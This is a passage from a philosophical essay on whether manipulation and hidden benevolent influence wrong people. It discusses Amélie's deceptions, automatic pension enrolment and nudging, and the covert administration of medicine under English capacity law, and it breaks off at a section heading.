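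Gibert's argument relies on examples in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse but does no serious harm and infringes no other right. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the sweaters will seem cheap and he will pay more for one. A lawyer picks a charismatic family man as an expert witness to win over the jury. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe, and the opponent starts taking bad shots. Gibert thinks that none of these people wrongs anyone. If she is right, making someone reason worse is not enough to wrong them.

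Gibert also describes a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. Nobody owes the hostage taker an apology afterwards, and Gibert takes this to show that the negotiator had no duty to him that she needed to override.

Parmer replies that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is still wrong unless something special justifies it. Parmer says of the games, similarly, that the conventions of boxing allow boxers to knock each other out, but this doesn't show that knocking people out is generally harmless. Players who join a game may likewise give up a right not to be manipulated while it lasts. In any case, not everybody accepts manipulation in the settings Gibert chose. Rugby players can be penalised for faking an injury, and some writers on negotiation object to bluffing.

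Gibert anticipates the appeal to conventions. She argues that if negotiators had each other's permission to worsen each other's reasoning, they could use any method to do it. But a negotiator may not use a man's secrets to shame him into a bad deal, even though she may flatter him. Parmer answers that permission is often limited in this way. Someone who lets a guest into her house has not agreed to let him smash the furniture. Similarly, the man in the negotiation has not given up his privacy.

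Parmer seems right about games. The saleswoman is a better example for Gibert, because a man looking for a sweater has not obviously entered a contest. But it is also less obvious that she does him no wrong, so the example doesn't settle much.

Massimo Renzo argues directly against Gibert in "Manipulation and Practical Agency" (2025). According to the journal that published it, Free & Equal (2025), he defends a new version of the claim that manipulation is wrong because it impairs practical reasoning, against accounts like hers that don't appeal to any distinctive non-moral feature. If Renzo is right that manipulators wrong people by turning against them their ability to respond to reasons, then Madeleine has a complaint as soon as the letter does this to her. On Gibert's view, showing that Amélie wronged Madeleine requires identifying another right that Amélie infringed.

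### Which right did Amélie infringe?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Gibert's view needs every clearly wrongful case of manipulation to infringe some right, and it needs independent reason to think that right exists. Without that independent reason, her defenders could invent a new right whenever they met an awkward case.

When manipulation does damage, it is fairly easy to identify a right that it infringes and to show that the right wasn't invented to explain the wrong. A con man infringes his victim's right to her savings, which people accept for reasons unrelated to con men. Both tasks are harder when the manipulation benefits its target, because she may lose nothing that she would otherwise have kept.

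Amélie takes Madeleine's letters and her own father's gnome, so Gibert could say that she infringed their property rights. But if Madeleine had read the letters aloud to her and Amélie had written the forgery from memory, the forged letter would still seem to wrong Madeleine, or at least to need a justification that Amélie could give her.

The obvious candidate is a right not to be misled. Gibert describes two friends, Molly and Sue, who both like Tom. Molly truthfully tells Tom, who is not tall, that Sue has only ever dated tall men. She hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert suggests that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of rights against interference and assumes this right while denying that there is a right against manipulation. He also doubts that anyone could construct a theory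 that forbids misleading people but permits manipulating them.

The charge of being ad hoc seems too harsh. People believed they were entitled not to be deceived long before anyone wrote about manipulation, and they rely on the same idea when they condemn fraud. That entitlement also explains fairly well what is wrong with the forged letter. Parmer has a better point when he says Gibert must explain why so many people complain of manipulation if manipulation is never what wrongs them. She could say that "you manipulated me" is shorthand for several more exact complaints, but she would then need to say what they are.

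The harder cases involve neither theft nor deceit. Suppose Amélie had bought a second gnome and sent her father photographs of it, while his own stayed in the garden. She would have taken nothing from him and told him nothing false. Gibert could say that he has no complaint, and this seems right for a few postcards. But suppose a daughter spends ten years steering her father towards selling his house and moving to the sea. She passes on only true articles about the coast, arranges for him to meet contented people who live there, and never lets him know she has a plan. He moves and is happier. If he found out, he might well feel that she had intruded on his life, even though she never lied to him or took anything of his.

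### A right to control one's own good

In *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)* (2026), Jonathan Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposes a right that might explain that reaction. He wants to make sense of the familiar but vague thought that paternalists offend against personal sovereignty. He starts from what philosophers call normative powers, which people use to change what others are allowed to do. A householder who says "come in" gives a visitor permission to enter, and she can withdraw it by asking him to leave. Parry argues that competent people have a similar right to control how others use their good.

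A person's good is not an object like a house, but Parry's abstract for a 2024 talk on the same argument helps clarify what using it means. Parry argues that when people reject a beneficial intervention, others may not cite its benefits to justify it. Suppose a man shoves his neighbour out of the path of a falling roof slate. Normally the benefit to the neighbour justifies the shove. But if the neighbour has said, while thinking clearly, that nobody is to push him around for his own good, then on Parry's view the benefit no longer helps justify the shove.

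The same reasoning applies to Madeleine. Amélie's only defence of the forged letter is that it made Madeleine happy. If Madeleine has the right to decide whether others may use her happiness to justify deceiving her, and she never gave Amélie permission to do so, then Amélie deceived her without an excuse.

However, Madeleine did not refuse Amélie's help, because she didn't know about it. If only a refusal could take away the excuse, helpers could keep it by never giving anyone the chance to refuse, which can't be right. In its announcement of the paper (2026), LSE words the claim more broadly, saying that people trespass when they seek to benefit others "without adequately consulting our will". This covers the letter, but it might also cover Bretodeau's tin and the anonymously paid hospital bill. Parry would presumably say that consultation can be adequate without a conversation. Nearly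 everyone wants their lost belongings back, so Amélie had good reason to think Bretodeau would too, but a neighbour could rarely guess safely whether someone would want a forged letter from a dead husband. This reply is sensible, although it makes most hard cases depend on what counts as adequate.

Parry's right meets the demand for independent support better than most candidates do. He offers it as a general account of paternalism, by analogy with the rights people already have over their bodies and property, not to rescue a theory of manipulation. It also seems to explain why the father could object to what the daughter with the ten-year plan did, since she made his good her project without asking him.

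But it applies to open help as well, so the counsellor who calls every Tuesday may infringe the right as much as the forger does. Someone who accepted both Gibert's view and Parry's could therefore say that Madeleine has two complaints, about the deceit and about the unrequested help, and that neither is about manipulation. Secrecy would still make things worse, because it also prevents Madeleine from using her right to refuse.

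The comparison to property has a more serious problem. A house can have a single owner whose permission everyone else needs, but Madeleine's happiness matters to her friends too, and they act with it in view whenever they are kind to her. If this always counted as using her good, they would need permission to cheer her up. Parry could avoid this result by limiting the right to acts that already need an excuse, such as lying or shoving. The right would then work only by taking the excuse away, which is enough to cover the forged letter. But the daughter with the ten-year plan didn't lie, steal or shove, so she may have done nothing that needed an excuse, and Gibert still couldn't name a right that she violated. Parry's proposal gives Gibert such a right only if trying to benefit someone without consulting them itself violates their right, and then Madeleine's friends would need her permission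 to be kind to her.

### Shiffrin on judging in someone else's place

In a 2000 paper on paternalism and contract law, the philosopher and legal theorist Seana Shiffrin argues that the complaint against paternalists is that they substitute their own judgment or agency for someone else's on a matter that is properly that person's to control, because they regard their own as in some way superior. They need not be aiming at the other person's good. This fits Amélie's treatment of her father well. Whether to travel is up to him, and he has decided to stay at home, but she thinks she knows better.

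Shiffrin and Parry would often object to the same acts, but not always. Suppose Amélie steers her father towards travelling because she thinks he is wrong to neglect a lonely sister in Lyon. She isn't justifying this by his good, so the right Parry describes does not apply, but Shiffrin could still object that she has put her judgment in place of his. Now suppose Amélie thinks Madeleine's judgment is as good as her own, and forges the letter only because Madeleine could hardly deceive herself with one. This weakens Shiffrin's complaint but not Parry's, although Amélie has still taken over something that was Madeleine's to deal with.

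Amélie might be right about her father, who has hardly left the house since his wife died. If she is, it is less clear why he should feel insulted. Someone who agrees with Shiffrin can answer that people have authority over some matters whether or not they handle them well, just as a better driver may not take the wheel of a bad driver's car without asking.

### Helpers who know too little

John Stuart Mill gave a different reason for leaving people alone in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that even the most ordinary man or woman knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. When the public interferes with purely personal conduct, he thought, it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. The philosopher Nigel Warburton illustrates Mill's view with the example that an adult of sound mind should be free to drink himself to death. Other people can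 reason with him but should not force him to stop.

It isn't obvious how Mill's opposition to paternalism applies to Amélie. Cholbi (2016) points out that some of Mill's remarks are about liberty, understood as the capacity to act as one desires, while others are about objectionable means such as compulsion, control and coercion. Amélie compels nobody, and Madeleine can still do whatever she could before. Mill's point about knowledge applies more directly, because outsiders can misjudge what is good for someone whatever means they use.

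The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this extension in *Evaluating Manipulation*, whose point about poorly informed outsiders also gave Amy's friends a reason for caution. He offers it as an objection to manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion on behalf of welfarists, who judge actions by how well people's lives go. He thinks Kantians should be prepared to agree that manipulation is wrong, though for very different reasons.

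The film supplies some evidence for the welfarists. Joseph spends his days in the café jealously watching his former girlfriend and muttering notes about her into a tape recorder. After Amélie pairs him with Georgette, he soon becomes jealous over Georgette too. If Amélie had openly suggested the match, Georgette could have told her why it was a bad idea. Ignorance is more dangerous in a secret helper than in an open one because people can't correct a plan they don't know about.

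All of this depends on the helper knowing too little. Mill himself thought that others may seize a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge and turn him back if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If Amélie somehow knew Madeleine's feelings and circumstances better than Madeleine did, the welfarist argument would give her no reason to hold back. It would even favour acting, since Amélie's choice would be better informed than Madeleine's.

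Knowing more about the person doesn't affect the arguments from rights in the same way. A decorator who knows exactly which shade of blue his neighbour would choose for her kitchen still may not let himself in and paint it. Similarly, if Madeleine has a right not to be deceived, or a right to decide what others may do for her own good, Amélie doesn't gain permission by learning more about her. But Amélie may gain a stronger reason to infringe the right, since a larger and more certain benefit could outweigh it.

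### Hanna's defence of paternalism

A welfarist can reasonably ask why anyone should respect such a right when the person who has it gains nothing from it. Jason Hanna raises a similar question in *In Our Best Interest* (2018), where he argues that people may intervene in someone's life whenever doing so serves that person's best interests and wrongs nobody else.

Part of the case for this view is that its opponents have trouble with the exceptions they allow. Nearly all of them agree with Mill that it is permissible to turn the man back from the bridge. They usually say that he doesn't know about the danger and that turning him back serves what he himself wants. But Amélie's father doesn't know how much he would enjoy seeing the world, and he presumably wants to be happy. An opponent can reply that he has decided to stay at home, whereas the man at the bridge never decided to get wet. This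 difference is real but less sharp than it looks, because both men are mistaken about where their choice will lead.

Hanna's view doesn't automatically favour the forged letter. In a 2015 article that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he suggests that at least some manipulation intentionally uses nonrational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". Someone who cares only about Madeleine's interests can count this against the letter, because people who reason from false beliefs often make bad decisions later. It is also unclear whether the letter benefits her. It does her a great deal of good if her good consists in feeling happy, but it may do nothing for her if her good consists in getting what she wants, because she wanted her husband to have loved her and a forgery can't make that true. A defender of paternalism could therefore condemn the letter without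 appealing to rights.

In the idealised case, though, Madeleine really is better off, whatever being better off consists in, and she never finds out. Hanna's view then implies that Amélie may forge the letter. The best reason to doubt this is that Madeleine, if she did find out, would probably be angry with Amélie as well as sad to lose the consolation. Hanna's defenders can say that she would be angry because the discovery hurt her, and that the idealised case rules the discovery out. This seems to get the explanation backwards. Thomas Nagel argued that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed, even if they never find out. Madeleine would likewise be angry about the forgery itself, which deceived her while she was still happy and knew nothing. Bretodeau, by contrast, would probably be grateful if he learned who had rung the phone.

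## Automatic pension enrolment and the defence of nudging

Amélie chose her neighbours one at a time and watched them before she acted. An employer who automatically enrols new staff in a pension acts for thousands of people at once, and knows even less about each of them than Amélie knew about Georgette. Many people still think automatic enrolment is harmless, because the employer tells no lies and lets anybody leave the plan. Some philosophers think it takes advantage of employees' inattention, and that employees could reasonably resent this even if they retire richer.

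### How a default works

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. If a company's pension plan is opt-in, a new employee who never fills in the form receives her full wage and saves nothing. If the plan is opt-out, the company pays part of her wage, perhaps 3%, into an investment account until she tells it to stop. She has the same options under both plans.

The best-known evidence that defaults matter comes from a large American company that switched its retirement plan from opt-in to opt-out in 1998. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found that by mid-1999, 86% of employees hired in the year after the switch were saving in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, who had had longer to join. Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees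 had chosen.

Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice. The difference matters morally because an employee who assumes the company knows what a sensible rate is has a reason for keeping the default, while one who keeps meaning to look at the form and never does is not acting on a reason. The first employee's reason may be a poor one, since the company may not have meant to advise her.

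### How much people gain

Early studies mostly measured how many people joined and how much they paid in while they stayed with the firm. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) also examined what happened to the money afterwards. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, and compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from first-year contributions, as the early studies would have done, suggests that these policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. The estimate fell to 0.6% when they accounted for what happened later.

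Part of the explanation is that people who aren't enrolled automatically often join later anyway. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* reproduces data showing that about 55% of employees hired before automatic enrolment were saving two months after they started, and about 80% were by the twentieth month. People also turn down automatic increases in their contributions more often than economists had expected. Across 21 plans, Choi and colleagues found that only 43% of employees accepted the first increase. Many employees leave their jobs before the employer's matching contributions fully belong to them, and departing employees withdraw 42% of the money as cash.

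Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nine firms is a small sample, but other researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) finds that the gains in saving seen after one year shrink to a modest average increase by the end of the third, though automatic enrolment still makes savings considerably less unequal.

A badly chosen default can leave people worse off. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan in which the employer matched only contributions above 12%, so contributing exactly 12% was probably a mistake. Employees who did so earned about a third less than the relationship between pay and contributions among their colleagues would predict. The default seems to have most affected the people who could least afford it.

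We can suppose that the employee benefits in an idealised case, but in a real case the size of the benefit matters to anyone who thinks that hidden influence is pro tanto wrong. A gain of 2.6% of income can outweigh a more serious wrong than a gain of 0.6% can.

### "As judged by themselves"

Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler are the best-known defenders of automatic enrolment. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003), they argue that employers and governments should steer people towards what is good for them without taking away their freedom to choose otherwise. They later called this method nudging. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters people's choices without removing any options or changing their costs much.

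This position depends on people being able to opt out easily. When critics say that nudges treat people as objects for officials to control, Sunstein replies in *Misconceptions about nudges* that nudges preserve freedom of choice and so people's capacity for agency. Leaving a pension plan is easy but takes some effort. Choukhmane estimates that employees behave as though the trouble of changing their contributions cost them about $250.

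Thaler and Sunstein also say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", not by the person who designs the nudge. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, gives the example of Edna, a professor who thinks joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but has never got round to it. The university switches to automatic enrolment, she stays in, and she is very glad. Sunstein compares this help to a satellite navigation device, which chooses the route but lets the driver choose the destination. Edna resembles Amy, whose friends also helped her do what she had already decided to do, except that nobody told Edna anything false.

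The standard is harder to apply to people who have not made up their minds. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch, but she would have been just as happy if the employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover. The same may be true of pension contributions. In the NBER data, almost everyone was saving within two months whether the default rate was 3% or 6%. Employees who would be content with either rate can't tell the employer which is better for them, so Sunstein accepts that the employer must then look directly at their welfare, or at what well-informed people actively choose. He also acknowledges that approval can be troubling when the nudge itself created it, and mentions the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother.

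In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) complains that Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* switches between two meanings of that phrase. The first concerns people who know they have a problem with self-control, and Sugden thinks there are fewer of them than nudgers suppose. The second concerns what people would prefer if they made no errors, which he regards as plain paternalism. Sunstein readily accepts the word "paternalism" and says the standard is meant to limit what paternalists may do. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had a problem with self-control.

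That result helps Sunstein less than he suggests, because someone can admit to having a weak will without agreeing that her employer should do something about it. On the other reading, there may be no error-free preference for a nudger to serve, since behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of the alternatives, according to Hausman (2022) in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*. The "as judged by themselves" standard therefore protects Edna quite well, because she wanted the result beforehand. It protects Mary much less, because she approved only afterwards, and approval of that kind is weak evidence that nobody wronged her, just as Amy's gratitude would be.

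### The charge that nudgers exploit inattention

Even in Edna's case, the method can seem objectionable, because the same procrastination that kept her out of the opt-in plan keeps her in the opt-out plan. LSE's *The richness of personal interests* objects that pension defaults take advantage of laziness and procrastination, which would keep people in the plan even if they had good reason to leave. High enrolment shows that the default changed what people did, but not that it served their interests.

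Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch gave the charge its best-known form in 2010. They accept that people's choices are full of mistakes even without nudging, but they say that deliberately shaping those choices "still imposes the will of one agent on another" (quoted in Douglas 2022, *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*). On this view, it doesn't matter that Edna would have been equally inattentive without the nudge, because nobody would have been using her inattention.

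The political theorist Martin Wilkinson agrees that what matters is whether somebody is trying to take control, and he therefore thinks many pension plans are not manipulative. Manipulators, he says, want to control someone's beliefs and actions in an underhand way. An employer who sets up an opt-out plan is not manipulating anyone if they recognise that some employees have good reasons not to save and want those employees to opt out. Wilkinson is more suspicious of officials who say they will try nudging and then regulate if it doesn't work, because they have evidently already decided on the result.

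This resembles the difference between the friends who would have accepted Amy's calm decision to go back and the friends who would have tricked her anyway. One way to tell the two sorts of nudger apart is to watch how they treat people who opt out. British law requires employers, about every three years, to re-enrol most eligible workers who have opted out. That could be a second chance for people who opted out in a hurry, or a refusal to accept their decision. The kinder reading seems right because workers can opt out again, though someone who has already opted out twice might disagree.

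But Wilkinson's account doesn't address part of the complaint. Suppose an employee has high-interest credit card debt and would be much better off taking her 3% contribution as pay, but she never looks at the form. She stays enrolled through inattention, whether her employer hoped she would stay or would have been happy for her to opt out. If she has a complaint against the well-meaning employer, it is that the employer was careless with her money, not that it controlled her.

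It is also unclear how much automatic enrolment hides. The deduction appears on every payslip, so an employee can easily find out that she is saving. She may never learn that the company chose an opt-out plan because it expected people like her not to react, but that is a much smaller secret than Amélie's. If, as Gibert thinks, manipulation wrongs people only by infringing some other right, the wrong might be that the employer diverts part of her wages before she has agreed. Since the money remains hers and she can stop the payments, any infringement would be slight.

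Wilkinson would have welcomed the nudge himself, because he worked for eight years before he got himself to join a pension scheme. He thinks people who agree to manipulation keep their autonomy, and that a small amount of manipulation can be justified even without agreement if it does enough good. He is most critical of nudgers who intend to control people, use underhand methods on those who haven't agreed, and achieve little.

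### Somebody has to choose a default

Thaler and Sunstein's main reply is that the employer has no neutral option. An employer with a pension plan must decide whether to enrol new staff who say nothing, and either choice will influence them. They conclude that some paternalism "cannot be avoided". Hausman and Welch partly agree. According to Collins's summary in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable.

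An employer could instead require every new employee to tick "yes" or "no" in the first week. This would remove most of the default's influence, but the employer would still need a rule for people who ignored the deadline.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry tests the reply with an example. A man is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. Just as the door closes, he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the car to make him late. Somebody was going to bump the rival anyway, but that hardly excuses the shove. Similarly, the entry argues, people are bound to be under some accidental non-rational influences, but this alone does not entitle anyone to use such influences on purpose.

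The example defeats the simple argument that whatever would have happened by accident may also be done deliberately. It applies less well to pensions, because the man on the train had the innocent alternative of standing still and letting the crowd move him. An employer who knows what each default does can't unlearn it, and if she tosses a coin to choose between opt-in and opt-out, she is still responsible for doing so. The man also meant to harm his rival. A closer parallel would be a passenger who has to lean one way or the other when the train brakes, and who leans so that a tired stranger drops into an empty seat. The stranger might be grateful, or might object that she could have sat down by herself.

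An employer does nothing wrong merely by having a default. But this leaves open whether she may choose one because employees who aren't paying attention will stay with it, and whether she may keep quiet about that reason. Even if she has to choose a default, she can still explain her choice.

### Douglas's vegetable spray

On a more ambitious version of the reply, a nudge wrongs nobody because it only replaces some influences with others of the same kind. Thomas Douglas calls this the Mere Substitution Defence and argues that it would excuse too much. He imagines a university cafeteria whose staff want customers to eat better. They could put the healthy food at eye level, which most people would not mind. Instead they spray a safe drug into the air that gives anyone who breathes it a mild desire for the flavours found in vegetables. The spray is visible, and many people know that some cafeterias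 use one, but most customers never suspect that theirs does. Many people would say that the spray wrongs those customers.

Yet people's choices in cafeterias are always under chemical influence. Salt makes them thirsty, and low blood sugar makes them ravenous. The staff seem to have replaced one set of chemical influences with another. The old influences were accidental, whereas the staff intended the new one, and the drug pushes people towards different food. Both points are equally true of moving the salad to eye level, and defenders of nudges have already said that they don't matter there.

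Douglas considers two ways of distinguishing the spray from nudging. The first is that the drug might feel different from ordinary hunger or be harder to resist. But we can imagine a weaker drug that feels just like an ordinary desire for carrots, and if small differences in strength mattered, they would count against some nudges too. The second, better suggestion is that the spray infringes people's right to bodily integrity. Douglas replies that this right probably rests on a deeper right to run one's own life, which opponents of nudging say nudgers infringe. Anyone who appeals to bodily integrity must therefore explain why changing people's desires with an inhaled drug infringes the deeper right while using their inertia to change their choices does not.

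Douglas leaves the defender four options: accept the spray, concede that some ordinary nudges wrong people, explain why the two differ, or insist that they differ without explaining why. In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* (2022), he makes the parallel argument that if nudges respect people's rationality in the ways Andreas Schmidt and Neil Levy claim, so do some brain interventions done without consent.

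A defender of pension defaults might say that the employer had to decide something about silent employees, whereas nobody had to spray anything. This distinction is sensible, but drawing it means giving up the claim that being of the same kind is enough. A critic could also answer that opt-in was the pension equivalent of not spraying, since wages normally go to the person who earned them. Conceding that some ordinary nudges wrong people seems less of a problem than Douglas suggests. Someone could accept that an unexplained default slightly wrongs employees who would object to it, and still think that an explained one wrongs nobody.

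### The hypothetical disclosure test

The political theorists Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea have developed a view of this kind. They say that influence is not manipulative if the influencer offers reasons she considers suitable and intends to give relevant, truthful information without hiding what bears on her intentions. A bare default comes with no stated reasons, so they count it as manipulative unless the reasons are already obvious. But they think manipulation comes in degrees, which they propose to measure with a hypothetical disclosure test. We imagine the influencer giving her full and honest reasons, and ask how much this would embarrass her and whether the people she influenced would feel manipulated if they heard her. The more embarrassing the reasons would be to state, the more manipulative the influence.

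Most employers could pass the first part easily. They might write, "We have enrolled you at 3% because people often put off joining and later wish they hadn't. Here is how to leave." Few managers would be embarrassed to send that. But if an employer had chosen a 12% default because matching only contributions above 12% saves the firm money and low-paid staff tend to stay at the default, no manager would want to sign a letter giving those reasons, although employees would see the same kind of deduction on their payslips. Nothing in the study by Beshears and colleagues suggests that the real firm reasoned this way.

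The second part gives different answers for different people. Edna would be pleased to hear the employer's reasons. The employee with the credit card debt might not be, and Dowding and Oprea would presumably say that the default manipulates her more than it does Edna. It is a little odd that one act, done for one reason, should manipulate one employee more than another. But it fits the thought that each employee has her own complaint, or has none.

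Embarrassment is a poor guide when the influencer is shameless. An employer who is passionate about thrift might happily announce that she thinks her staff are too irresponsible to look after their own money. Wilkinson makes a similar objection to the publicity principle, which requires those in power to use only policies they could openly defend. Dowding and Oprea can answer that the staff would object even if the employer did not. This makes the reaction of the people affected the more important half of the test.

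If an employer actually sends the letter, the imaginary one is unnecessary. Dowding and Oprea note that Singapore writes to residents when they turn 21 to tell them about its opt-out rule on organ donation. Amélie could not have told Madeleine that her letter was forged without destroying whatever good the forgery did. Whether a default resembles the Singapore letter or the forgery depends on whether it still works once people know about it.

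### Telling people that they are being nudged

*Nudgeability*, a review of when people are susceptible to nudges, reports the common claim that nudges work only "in the dark", when people are unaware of them. It also reports the finding that many people don't notice a nudge unless someone points it out. Telling them might make them feel pushed and lead them to resist.

George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in 2015 by asking people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, which records the treatment someone wants if she becomes too ill to say. The form had an answer already selected. They told some people about this default before they began and others afterwards, then let them revise their answers. The default still influenced people's choices. In a laboratory experiment published in 2018, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues gave people money and suggested a default contribution to climate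 protection. Some participants were told that the default might influence them, some were told its purpose and some were told both. The default raised contributions, and none of this information significantly weakened its effect.

Later work mostly agrees. Paunov and his co-authors pooled 19 studies that compared open nudges with unexplained ones and found no difference in how well they worked. The published version, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), reports that disclosure tended to make nudges more effective in online studies and in studies that changed the structure of the decision, as defaults do. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022), an earlier experiment on digital defaults, reports that people complied more when the designers volunteered an explanation, perhaps because this made them seem trustworthy. Openness may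 also affect how people feel about a nudge. *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices* reports that shoppers were substantially more willing to accept a pre-filled grocery cart when they were told about the default.

These results support the employer who sends a letter more than the one who says nothing. If a default works as well when employees are told about it, secrecy adds nothing to the benefit, so the employer can't use the benefit to justify secrecy. The employer can then both help Edna and be honest with her.

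The results are weaker as evidence that defaults don't manipulate. People can know about an influence and still give in to it, as the parent of the nagging teenager does. Some participants who kept the default after reading the explanation presumably agreed with it. Others may have found it reasonable but kept the default out of inertia. Susser and colleagues expect people to take an influence into account once they notice it, but an unchanged average doesn't show whether anyone did.

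It is unclear how far these findings apply to pensions. *Transparency and nudging* finds the evidence generally consistent but warns that conceptual and methodological problems significantly limit what one can conclude from it. In the 2025 analysis by Bruns and colleagues, 88% of the effects came from default nudges, the kind used in automatic enrolment, but all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. Making a hypothetical choice in a study is quite unlike leaving a real pension enrolment unchanged for years. *Defaults at Work*, a field experiment on stand-up desks, notes that earlier researchers had not tested disclosure in real workplaces.

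### How strong nudges are

Most nudges have weak effects, which makes Hausman and Welch's worry about one person's will replacing another's less serious. In *RCTs to Scale*, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) examined 126 trials that two large American nudge units had run on about 23 million people. On average, the nudges increased the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 1.4 percentage points. The average in academic journals was 8.7 points, and DellaVigna and Linos attribute much of the difference to publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. In *Signal vs. Noise*, Stehlík (2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies. It found a small positive effect that became indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias.

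Such averages can hide large differences in effect, because they combine reminders, posters and redesigned forms that have little in common. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that nudgers control people. If a letter changes what one or two people in a hundred do, the rest have evidently kept control of their decisions.

But if hidden influence wrongs people by changing their reasons for acting, the one or two whose decisions it did change have the same complaint no matter how many of their neighbours threw the letter away. A weak nudge also does little good, so its designer has less to say in its defence.

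Most of the trials that DellaVigna and Linos examined tested letters, emails and similar messages rather than defaults like automatic pension enrolment. A default that raises participation from 49% to 86% changes what more than a third of new employees do, at least for a while. An employer therefore can't justify leaving the default unexplained by saying that its effect is small.

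## Medicine hidden in a patient's food

When carers secretly crush a tablet into a patient's soup, she has usually already refused the medicine, unlike an employee who simply never opens her pension form. The lies to Amy and Madeleine worked by changing what they believed, whereas hidden medicine leaves the patient's decision unchanged but keeps it from having any effect. This makes it the plainest case of bypassing someone's agency for her own good.

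The patient still chooses to eat the soup, and she would presumably leave it if she knew what was in it. But the forged letter could work only if Madeleine read it and was moved by it, whereas the patient only has to swallow the medicine. A blood-pressure tablet works without changing her opinions, but an antipsychotic can change what she believes and how she feels, including how she feels about being treated.

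### Who does it, and how often

Nurses crush tablets for people who can't swallow them whole, as well as to hide medicine from patients. ELFT's *Covert administration of medicines policy* (2015), written for hospital wards in an east London NHS trust, uses "covert administration" only for medicine that staff deliberately disguise to conceal it from the patient. *Nurses’ knowledge and practice regarding mixing medications with food* reports a survey of 200 nurses in a developing country, in which 36% said they never crushed medicine to conceal it from patients, while about a quarter said they did so often or very often.

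Relatives of psychiatric patients often give them hidden medicine at home. For *Study on covert administration of medications practices* (2023), Hegde, Gowda and colleagues interviewed 300 people caring for outpatients with severe mental illness in India. Ninety-six of the patients (32%) had received hidden medicine at least once. About half of the caregivers had used threats when patients refused medicine, and about a third had pleaded. Caregivers were much more likely to have hidden medicine in the past year if the patient did not recognise that he was ill.

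The best-known English figure for dementia care dates from 2000, when Treloar and colleagues reported that 71% of 34 units hid medicine in food or drink at least sometimes. As *Concealment of drugs in food and beverages in nursing homes* points out, they did not report how many residents were given medicine this way, so a unit that did it once a year counted the same as one that did it every morning. An earlier Norwegian survey found the practice in 46% of wards for elderly patients.

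Majkic, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *Natural language processing application to identify covert administration of medicines*, searched the records of a large mental health trust in south London and confirmed that 43 patients, mostly in services for older people, had been given medicine covertly. In 41 of these cases, staff had assessed the patient's mental capacity and met to discuss the patient's interests. This is reassuring, but the search could find only cases that someone had recorded. It also found a family who were covertly medicating a relative without any professional's approval.

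Carers usually hide medicine because the alternatives, leaving an ill person untreated or holding her down and injecting her, seem worse. *Medication administration in aged care facilities*, a systematic review, reports that covert doses seemed less invasive and less time-consuming than verbally or physically coercing residents. Saving time benefits the staff but may not benefit the resident.

### Where English law draws the line

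Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, people have capacity to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough, weigh it up and communicate a choice. Someone may have capacity for one decision and lack it for another, and an unwise choice does not prove that they lack capacity.

If a patient with capacity refuses medicine, staff must in general respect her refusal, and according to ELFT it would be unlawful to medicate her covertly. The size of the benefit makes no difference. A woman who understands that a daily tablet would save her life may turn it down, and her doctor may not put it in her tea. (Mental health law separately lets doctors treat some detained patients for mental disorder without their consent.)

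If she lacks capacity, her carers may hide the medicine when this is in her best interests. They have to consider her past and present wishes, feelings and values as well as her health. The Care Quality Commission, the regulator in England, tells them to assess her capacity, hold a best-interests meeting and ask a pharmacist how to conceal the drug safely, since crushing can spoil some tablets.

Much therefore depends on how capacity is assessed. In the Court of Protection's *An NHS Trust v XB & Ors* (2020), a man in a high-security psychiatric hospital refused drugs for high blood pressure. The court, which makes decisions for people who lack capacity, declared it lawful to give him the drugs covertly because he might die without them. It found that he lacked capacity because he did not accept that he had the condition. This is reasonable, since someone who cannot believe that his blood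 pressure is high cannot weigh the danger of leaving it untreated. But it also means that a patient's disagreement with his doctors can permit them to stop trying to persuade him. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Covert medication and involving the Court of Protection*, XB's siblings accepted that he might need the treatment if his life was at risk, but wanted a court to consider it first.

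### AG v BMBC

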